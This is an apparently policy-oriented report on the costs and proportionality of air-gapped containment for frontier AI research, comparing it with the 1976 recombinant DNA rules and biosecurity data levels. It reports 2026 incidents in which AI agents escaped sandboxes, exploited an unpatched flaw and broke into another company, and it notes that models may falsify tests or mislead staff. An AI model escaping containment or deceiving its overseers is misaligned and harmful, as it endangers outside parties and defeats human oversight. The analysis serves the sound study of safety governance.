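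| OpenAI's second pause | At most eleven days | Network isolation and other safeguards |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks | Response to two incidents |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Security of the weights, and alignment |

The experiments awaiting migration are the clearest example of isolation delaying research, but OpenAI did not say how many there were or how much work they represented. The two-week pause served several purposes, and OpenAI did not say how much of it went to each. An air-gapped cluster would still have the monitoring overhead, because an agent could still take over systems inside it.

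The pauses also came mostly from changing a system while people were using it. A company that built an isolated cluster from the start might avoid them, but it would face other burdens for as long as it ran the cluster.

### Daily work on an isolated cluster

The ability to train across several sites is probably the biggest loss. The SL5 draft requires large updates to travel between sites on disks, and the delay is a bigger problem than the volume of data. A courier who carried two terabytes between sites once a day would match the average rate of a 185-megabit-per-second link. But in ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step. At one step every ten seconds, each site would take 8,640 steps between deliveries, and by then the sites' copies of the model could be very different.

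Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily deliveries only for reinforcement learning, where each site can spend much of the day running the model on tasks before the results have to be combined. For other training, the company would need one site with enough space and electricity for the whole run.

The rules on testing and signing code burden interpretability research most. This research studies a model's internal workings, so it has to run inside the weight enclave, and researchers usually work by running a few lines of code, looking at the result and trying something else. Rules meant to make AI safer could therefore slow some of the safety research that people most want done.

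Researchers also lose any AI coding assistant that runs on another company's servers. A frontier developer can install its own model on the isolated cluster. Other organizations have to persuade a supplier to provide an offline copy, or use a model whose weights are freely available.

Security patches arrive late for the same reason as other software. An air gap partly makes up for the delay, since outsiders can't reach the unpatched machine over the internet. But it doesn't protect the machine from an agent that is already inside, like the agents that used an unpatched Linux flaw at OpenAI in July. A company that wants to contain its models on an air-gapped cluster would therefore need a fast route for urgent patches, which would leave less time to check what comes in.

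Anyone who needs the isolated network could no longer work from home unless their home met SCIF standards. The most a company could offer is a SCIF-standard office in another city.

The vetting rules affect employees' private lives. Staff at the third of the draft's five levels must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth level they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they accept restrictions after they leave the company. The company rescreens everyone every 13 to 18 months, most often at the highest level. These conditions could make hiring difficult in a field where people come from many countries and often change employers.

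The rule that two authorised people must always be present is expensive too. A room that stays open day and night needs two people for 168 hours a week, or 336 hours of work. At 40 hours each, that takes more than eight full-time staff, without allowing for holidays and illness.

### Equipment is cheaper than lost time

Even a $100,000 data diode costs little compared with a frontier training run, and MIRI roughly estimates that shielding and jammers would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster itself.

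The effect on people's work is much less certain. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, argue that SCIFs provide a lot of security for little investment. But they leave a proper cost analysis for later, and they do not know whether working in a SCIF would cut an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten.

That range matters far more than the price of the hardware. Suppose 100 researchers cost $500,000 a year each, or $50 million in total. Losing 20% of their output would waste $10 million a year, enough to buy 100 of the $100,000 diodes. A tenfold drop in productivity would waste $45 million a year. Nobody appears to have published a measurement for AI research that would narrow the range. A company could get one by having two similar teams do the same project, one of them on an isolated network.

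### Who bears the costs

OpenAI will not bill its customers for the monitoring overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The computing power therefore comes out of OpenAI's own budget, where it competes with research. At Anthropic, moving 150 engineers presumably slowed work on products. Customers of both companies may also wait longer for new models.

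A company's losses depend partly on what its rivals do. Nolan points out that if a developer slows down too much, it may lose customers to a competitor with a better model. When OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in the summer, neither fell far behind the other. A company that was the only one to isolate its research would not have that protection, and it would fall further behind the longer the isolation lasted. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions by individual companies.

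### Universities and small companies

Almost anyone can afford some physical isolation, and for small experiments careful design matters more than money. Calgary's virus laboratory was a single locked room, and a university can build a data diode for the price of a textbook.

Rules meant to stop state attackers are harder on small organisations, because many of the costs are the same whatever the organisation's size. Eight extra staff would nearly double a research group of ten but would hardly matter to a company with several thousand employees. Small companies also tend to rent their computers from a cloud provider, so they cannot disconnect the cables or decide who enters the building.

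Small buyers have little influence over suppliers either. A chip maker will listen if a customer that buys hundreds of thousands of chips asks for the security features in the SL5 draft, but it will hardly listen to a university. Thiergart and colleagues mention an alternative that does not depend on the chip maker, which is to restrict the chip to programs that engineers have verified cannot leak data. That requires specialist engineers, and the largest laboratories are also best able to hire them.

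If governments required the strictest isolation for all advanced AI research, they would strengthen the largest laboratories. The danger is smaller if the rules apply only to models above a high capability threshold, as in the SL5 draft, because few other organisations can train such models. But the rules would still affect outsiders who want to study the models.

Volkov and colleagues describe how fear of leaks can shut out these researchers. In January 2024 a large model from the French company Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of a company Mistral had shared it with. Meta had planned to release LLaMA gradually to researchers and partners, but the model leaked a week after the announcement. Neither leak came from a safety audit, but a company could still respond by giving auditors only the access customers have, which lets them send questions and read the answers.

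Volkov and colleagues think withholding model weights from outside auditors prevents leaks effectively but makes audits much worse. Without the weights, auditors have to look for bad behaviour by trial and error and can do almost no interpretability research. The developer also becomes the only judge of most of its own safety claims.

### Isolating less, preparing early and admitting auditors

OpenAI has tried using software controls to isolate only its most sensitive work. In August it applied its strictest rules to its Astra models and to cybersecurity experiments, and let some other research resume under lighter rules. This saved time, but less research stayed under the lighter rules than OpenAI had planned. After the September escape, OpenAI ended live web access for all frontier training.

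A physical "weight enclave" would reduce the burden on researchers less than its name suggests, because under the SL5 draft the research network around it is air-gapped too. Researchers on that network can run unreviewed code, but they still work in a shielded room and import software by hand. A company could reduce the burden further by air-gapping only the enclave and leaving the rest of its research on the internet. That would protect the weights fairly well, but an agent working outside the enclave would then be able to attack other people's systems.

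The SL5 Task Force mainly addresses this burden by planning to prepare now and switch within six months when the need arises. OpenAI's experience that summer supports preparing early, since the company had to sort through its experiments one at a time while they stood idle. Early preparation also leaves time for trial and error. If a company finds in a rehearsal that its staff cannot work without some outside tool, it can negotiate an offline version, whereas in an emergency it would probably ban the tool.

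Preparation costs money even if the company never makes the switch. Shielding is cheaper to include in a new building than to add later. A vetted workforce is harder to keep in reserve, because screening expires and people leave. No company is publicly known to have switched to SL5 or rehearsed the switch, so the six-month target is untested.

For outside auditors, Volkov and colleagues propose secure reading rooms built like SCIFs. Visitors would hand in their phones and have full access to the model, but could not take drives or papers in or out. The rooms could be in universities and in cities with many AI companies, and some universities already have SCIFs that researchers might share. Since each room would need a link to powerful computers, academics could also use it to study models they could not afford to run themselves.

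A reading room at a university would be harder to combine with an air gap. The link to the developer's cluster would have to meet the same standards as the cluster's other connections, and the SL5 draft's access rules would require an employee with the highest clearance to escort each visitor. Putting the room at the developer's site would be simpler, but auditors would have to travel there and the developer would control who could enter.

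Volkov and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, a locked-down laptop that connects only to the developer's research system and has no USB ports or printer. Copying weights through the laptop would be very slow, but someone could still photograph the screen. The laptop also needs a network connection from the auditor's location, so it is unsuitable for an air-gapped cluster.

Secure reading rooms for frontier models remain a proposal, but developers have begun to let some outsiders in. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI and Anthropic also asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review their summer incidents. These arrangements give a few chosen organisations deeper access than customers have, but they do not yet help university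 researchers whom no developer has invited.

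## Matching containment to risk

Whether these burdens are justified depends on the research. A measure is proportionate if it reduces the risk, no lighter measure would be enough, and the remaining burden is justified. Researchers have to assess this separately for theft, for a model that acts on outside systems, and for discarded hardware, because a measure can be essential against one of these risks and useless against another.

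### Four projects

An air gap would reduce the risk very little for a university group training a small language model on public text with a few rented chips. The weights are worth almost nothing to a thief, who could train a similar model, and the model is too weak to break into anything. A firewall, separate accounts and a sandbox for any code the model writes would be enough. However, a small model is not always low-risk. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 used a model that fits on one graphics chip. A small model trained on patients' records would also need stricter protection, for the patients' sake.

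A group that studies published weights has no reason to guard them against theft, because a thief could download the same file. The remaining danger comes from the model's actions and depends on the experiment. If the researchers only examine the model's internal activity, there is hardly anything to contain. If they give it hacking tools and let it run, they need to isolate it. This is fairly easy with a finished model, because its weights and software only have to be brought in once. If they retrain it to be better at something dangerous, the new weights are worth stealing.

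The answers change when a company tests a frontier model's hacking skills with its safety filters removed. An air gap around the whole test environment would have prevented nearly all the harm to outsiders in the summer of 2026. Sandboxes alone did not prevent that harm, and sandboxes with fast monitoring have had only a short trial. The burden is modest by the standards of AI research, because the tasks are fixed in advance, staff can load the software packages beforehand, and the work can run on its own machines without delaying other research. The air gap therefore passes on all three counts, except for tests that need the live internet, where the company would have to build imitation websites or go without the result.

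The hardest case is a frontier training run meant to automate AI research. An air gap would make it much harder to steal the model, and harder for the model to attack anyone outside, but it would not stop the model from falsifying its tests or misleading the staff who read its work. Lighter controls failed repeatedly at OpenAI in 2026, and it is too early to know how well the rebuilt ones will work. An air gap would burden this project more than the other three, but nobody has measured that burden. To decide whether it is justified, the company needs some idea of how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Biologists had to make a similar decision in the 1970s with hardly any data.

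### The recombinant DNA rules of 1976

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists assemble from different sources, for example by inserting a frog's gene into a bacterium. In 1973 some of the scientists working on it began to worry that they might accidentally make a harmless microbe infectious. A committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that the effectiveness of containment "should match the estimated risk as closely as possible".

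Nobody could estimate the risk without doing some of the experiments. *Trust in Science*, a study of bans on research, quotes a participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who described the analysis of benefits and hazards as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". So the scientists started with strict containment, experimented inside it and revised the rules as they learned.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar conclusions into guidelines in June 1976. They banned some experiments outright and defined four levels of physical containment for the rest, which an NIH official described in a 1983 history (Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*):

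- P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory of the kind found in any hospital.
- P2 added special practices and equipment, above all safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 required air to flow inward through the whole laboratory, as if the room were one large hood.
- P4 confined all experiments to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through glove ports, with a further set of barriers around them.

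The guidelines paired these with three levels of biological containment, which meant using microbes that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. For the higher levels, scientists altered K-12 so that it needed nutrients that are scarce in nature, or died in sunlight. The guidelines required a specific combination of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment.

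Local politicians did not always trust the scientists to police themselves. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents reviewed it. The members included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, and Talbot writes that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with a few additions.

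### Why NIH relaxed them

Donald Fredrickson, who was director of NIH at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules needed changing within six months. His criticisms are partly of himself. The molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not consulted enough experts on infection, who would have told them how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. NIH had also published the rules without any procedure for revising them. They barely changed for thirty months while public hearings, proposed laws and lawsuits accumulated, including a lawsuit to stop an experiment meant to measure the risk.

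Participants in a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 reached a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments, exempted those it considered least hazardous and added a procedure for revising the rules. It then changed them about every three months, partly on the basis of results from risk experiments it funded.

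Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, reports that in January 1980 NIH reduced the physical containment for some experiments with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used. By July 1981 it had exempted K-12 research from the guidelines altogether, so most of the field went from special containment to none within about five years. Two prominent scientists proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

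The strict rules of 1976 were not necessarily a mistake, even though scientists had made millions of recombinant clones by 1983 without any demonstrated harm. Nobody knew in 1976 that this would happen, and much of the delay came from the lack of a procedure for revising the rules, which NIH could have included from the start. Fredrickson complained of "dangerous overreaction" but still concluded that uncertainty about a risk is a compelling reason for caution.

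### How risk sets the level today

Biologists use four biosafety levels, which US health agencies had established by 1979, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Level 1 is for microbes that do not make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for those that cause deadly diseases that often have no treatment. A separate scale sorts the microbes themselves into four risk groups. The risk group is the starting point for choosing a level, and a committee at each institution then considers what the scientists plan to do.

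NIH is rewriting its rules to shift attention from low-risk to high-risk work. At present a local committee needs NIH's approval to lower the containment of any project. A draft policy of August 2026 would let the committee decide for microbes in risk group 2, but would still require NIH's approval for the first such request involving groups 3 and 4 (NIH, 2026). It would also let a single committee member approve some routine work. ABSA International (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, had asked for a change of this kind, telling NIH that reporting minimal-risk exposures was a burden that might add nothing.

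US policy on the most dangerous research became stricter in July 2026, when the White House banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces rules based on a limited list of pathogens with an assessment of what the research could lead to.

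Several rules in the draft biosafety policy would be useful for AI. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the local committee may not approve work on a new, unclassified microbe until NIH has set a minimum containment level, so the people who want to do the experiment do not guess it themselves. Each approval expires after at most three years, and any change that could affect safety requires a new review first. The committee must have at least two members from outside the institution, and nobody may vote on a project they are involved in.

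### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a bacterium, the agents that escaped at OpenAI in July looked for the weak point in their container. This makes a safety record much harder to rely on, because a container that has held a hundred weaker models may fail with the next one.

NIH could relax its rules for K-12 permanently because the strain stays much the same. Finding one AI model harmless is weak evidence that its successor will be, because the successor may have new abilities. Recombinant DNA also looked safer the longer biologists worked with it, whereas the most serious AI containment failures came in 2026, after years in which few people had worried about them.

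Another difference is that a frontier model is worth stealing, while most recombinant bacteria were of no interest to spies. An AI laboratory therefore has to keep intruders out as well as contain the model. The NIH guidelines also never bound companies that took no federal money. Those companies did only a small part of the work in biology in 1976, but private companies develop the leading AI models.

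Biological containment may be the most important safeguard that AI lacks. K-12 was safe partly because it could hardly live outside the laboratory, even if the doors and filters failed. The nearest equivalent in AI is to leave dangerous subjects out of a model's training, so that an escaped or stolen copy cannot do much harm. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, tried this by leaving out viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms. The model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. But other researchers later trained it further on such viruses and its predictions improved, so the protection lasts only while the data is hard to get.

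### Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose restricting such data. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. The levels are named after the laboratory biosafety levels, but the two sets of numbers do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access |
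|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Users whose activity the provider logs and monitors |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new hosts or avoid detection | Users with verified identities |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe illness or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular project |
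| BDL-4 | What makes possible pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Users who have also passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. The environment would accept no incoming internet connections and would control which packages users install. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside. This setup resembles the weight enclave in the SL5 draft, but without the air gap. Similar systems already let researchers in England and the United States study health records, but none has handled large-scale AI training.

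The proposal is a good example of strict control for a narrow class. Bloomfield and colleagues want most scientists never to notice it, and they would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. They also conclude from NIH's record that scientists should get a decision by a guaranteed date and be able to appeal, that the rules should cover private companies, and that the body enforcing the rules should not also fund the research.

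Their levels are vague in the same way as the older rules they criticise. They object to policies that ask scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", then use the same phrase to define each level from BDL-1 upward. They do say an expert board should replace these definitions with precise ones that name virus families and quantities of data. They also assume that models need laboratory measurements to learn the most dangerous things. If models could learn them from genetic sequences alone, much of the important data would be at BDL-1 or already public, and the levels would need revising.

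### What should trigger stricter containment in AI

AI has no accepted equivalent of a risk group. Babcock and colleagues based their light, medium and heavy levels of containment on what researchers believe they are building. Light measures are for groups that do not expect to reach human-level AI, and only need to stop such a system from escaping before the group notices the breakthrough. Medium measures are for researchers who think they might be close, and should keep costs "within the same order of magnitude". Heavy measures are for a superintelligence, and Babcock and colleagues would accept them only with strong theoretical reasons to think the measures cannot fail.

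By that standard, an air gap is probably a medium measure. It would count as heavy only if it cut researchers' output about tenfold, the most pessimistic figure Volkov and colleagues considered for work in a secure room. But a trigger that depends on researchers' own expectations is weak, because those most confident that their system is harmless will take the fewest precautions.

OpenAI uses tested capability instead. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model unless the work met stricter security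 requirements. This standard puts the burden of proof in the right place because, like NIH's rule for unclassified microbes, it makes missing evidence a reason to wait.

The threshold was too high to prevent the July incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and only "Critical" models also needed them during development. OpenAI had rated its earlier models High, and Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. A model below the Critical threshold therefore apparently broke into another company during an internal test.

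Those tests were dangerous partly because of how OpenAI ran them. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* points out that the escapes happened with safeguards deliberately lowered. OpenAI seems to agree, since it now applies its strictest controls to every cyber-related experiment and to all work with Astra. The controls it lists do not include an air gap.

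Any trigger based on test results has the problem that Kourilsky described at Asilomar. A company learns that a model is dangerous by testing it, so it has to run the first tests before it knows how much containment they need. The sensible course is to run them under the containment that the worst plausible result would require, then relax the containment if the result is better. A company can only do this if the stricter facility already exists.

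RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes what it would take to protect a given research idea from a given attacker. It sets no trigger for applying that protection, leaving each organisation to decide which ideas deserve it. The two lowest of its five levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The two highest could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

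This is reasonable for a company's trade secrets, since the company loses the most if they leak. It works less well for ideas that could help someone build a dangerous system, because other people would bear much of the harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tell organisations to consider an idea's potential for misuse, but a company has little commercial reason to give that potential much weight.

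### What the law requires

The main rules in Europe and California require companies to write down how they manage risk, and leave the choice of safeguards largely to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* summarises both. The EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

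Neither set of rules, in this account, requires an air gap. The best evidence of how a company interprets them is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI complies with both. In it, OpenAI promises safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk". Its list of security measures, which OpenAI says is not exhaustive, includes encryption, staff screening and sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic by default, but does not include an air gap.

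In their NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson see an occasional need for air gaps. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier NIST publications ended up in federal contracts, so companies that sell to the government may eventually have to follow this one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says AI laboratories currently either treat their clusters like ordinary data centres or improvise. It proposes adapting an existing NIST catalogue of security controls to AI training.

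California's approach gives companies a reason to avoid specific promises in their frameworks. A company that promised to test dangerous models behind an air gap could be fined for breaking the promise, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate isolation". The frameworks are already vague. SaferAI, a non-profit, graded twelve of them on 65 criteria for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and the median score was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company is willing to accept. Without such a statement, outsiders cannot judge whether a company's containment is proportionate.

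### Should governments require air-gapped tests?

After the July incident, two security executives told Alspach that air gaps should become normal for testing models with strong hacking skills. Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture said that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore", because agents will look for flaws that let them move from one layer to the next. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said that developing such models includes a responsibility to test them safely. Both work for firms that sell security services. Neither explicitly called for a law, but their reasoning supports one.

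The case for a legal requirement is strongest where the people at risk had no say. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, and it could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful developer. OpenAI's mistaken confidence in its sandbox suggests that a company's own assurance is not enough, and an outsider can inspect an air gap more easily than software settings. A common rule would also keep careful developers from falling behind, since every competitor would face the same delay.

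Much of the case against blanket containment rules comes from work on other subjects. Babcock and colleagues warn that if containment is too inconvenient, a researcher will eventually break something critical to get around it. A badly run air gap, with people smuggling in USB drives to save time, could be worse than a good firewall. Fredrickson shows how a hastily written rule can remain in force after people have abandoned the beliefs behind it. Bloomfield and colleagues want restrictions on data to stay narrow so that most research remains open. A rule that covered all AI testing would burden universities and small auditors the most.

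Supporters of a containment requirement can answer most of these objections by narrowing it. It could apply only when a company tests a model above a stated level of hacking ability, gives it tools and removes its usual safeguards. Few organisations run such tests, and almost no university does. The rule could include a procedure for revision, which the NIH guidelines of 1976 lacked, and could let testers apply for an exception when a test needs the live internet. Smaller testers could share a site. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology told Alspach that his firm already runs a centre where customers can test AI hacking tools away from live systems, though he did not say whether it is air-gapped.

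A narrow rule that covers only tests would have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, but not the many 2026 incidents that happened in training, including OpenAI's September escape. Supporters of a narrow rule have not solved this problem. Extending the rule to training would cover those incidents, but it would cost far more, and there is no working example to copy. The evidence therefore supports a requirement for unsafeguarded cyber tests much more strongly than one for frontier training.

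### A break-even calculation

For the training run that automates AI research, a rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. All the figures here are invented. Suppose isolation costs $20 million a year, about what a company would lose if 200 researchers, each costing $500,000, became 20% less productive. Suppose also that it cuts the annual chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.2%, a reduction of 0.8 percentage points. The company breaks even when the reduction multiplied by the loss equals the cost:

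0.008 × loss = $20 million, so loss = $2.5 billion

Isolation pays for itself on average only if a disaster would cost more than $2.5 billion. OpenAI's governance framework counts a risk as severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A purely financial loss of $1 billion would not justify isolation here, because preventing it would be worth only $8 million a year.

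The answer changes a lot with the probabilities, which nobody knows.

| Annual chance of disaster without isolation | With isolation | Loss at which isolation breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $500 million |
| 1% | 0.2% | $2.5 billion |
| 1% | 0.8% | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | $25 billion |

The third row describes an air gap that does little to prevent the real danger, for example because the most likely disaster begins when a researcher acts on a model's bad advice. The break-even loss is then four times as high, although the research is equally dangerous. A company that argues only about the size of the risk could easily overlook this.

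A company can still estimate when isolation is worthwhile if its experts disagree about the risk. Suppose they think the annual risk could be 5%, 1% or 0.1%, and the company considers each figure equally likely. If isolation removes four-fifths of the risk in each case, the average reduction is (4 + 0.8 + 0.08) ÷ 3, or about 1.6 percentage points, and isolation breaks even if the loss it guards against is about $1.2 billion. This is lower than the $2.5 billion for the middle estimate because the 5% figure contributes most of the average. If the company gives the 5% figure only a one in ten chance of being right, and splits the rest equally between the other two, the break-even loss goes back up to about $2.5 billion. The most useful question for the experts to debate is therefore how likely the 5% figure is to be right.

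A clean record does little to settle that argument. A company would get through three years without a disaster 97% of the time if the annual risk were 1%, and 99.7% of the time if it were 0.1%. Near misses, such as the escapes of 2026, are more informative because there are more of them, but someone still has to judge how many near misses there are for each disaster.

The calculation so far compares isolation with doing nothing, but if a lighter measure exists, isolation should be compared with that. Suppose better sandboxes and monitoring cost $5 million a year and cut the risk from 1% to 0.4%. Isolation then costs an extra $15 million and removes only another 0.2 percentage points, so the possible loss must reach $7.5 billion, instead of $2.5 billion, for isolation to break even. With a possible loss of $3 billion, isolation would be worthwhile compared with doing nothing, but the lighter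 measure would save more money overall. The figures for the lighter measure assume that it works as well as its designers expect, and OpenAI's did not in July.

The value of isolation also depends on whose losses the company counts. If a disaster would cost $5 billion in total but the company would pay only $1 billion of it, isolation is worth $8 million a year to the company and $40 million a year to society as a whole. If isolation cost $20 million, the company would refuse to isolate the run, even though society would benefit. This is the main economic argument for letting someone other than the developer set the level of containment.
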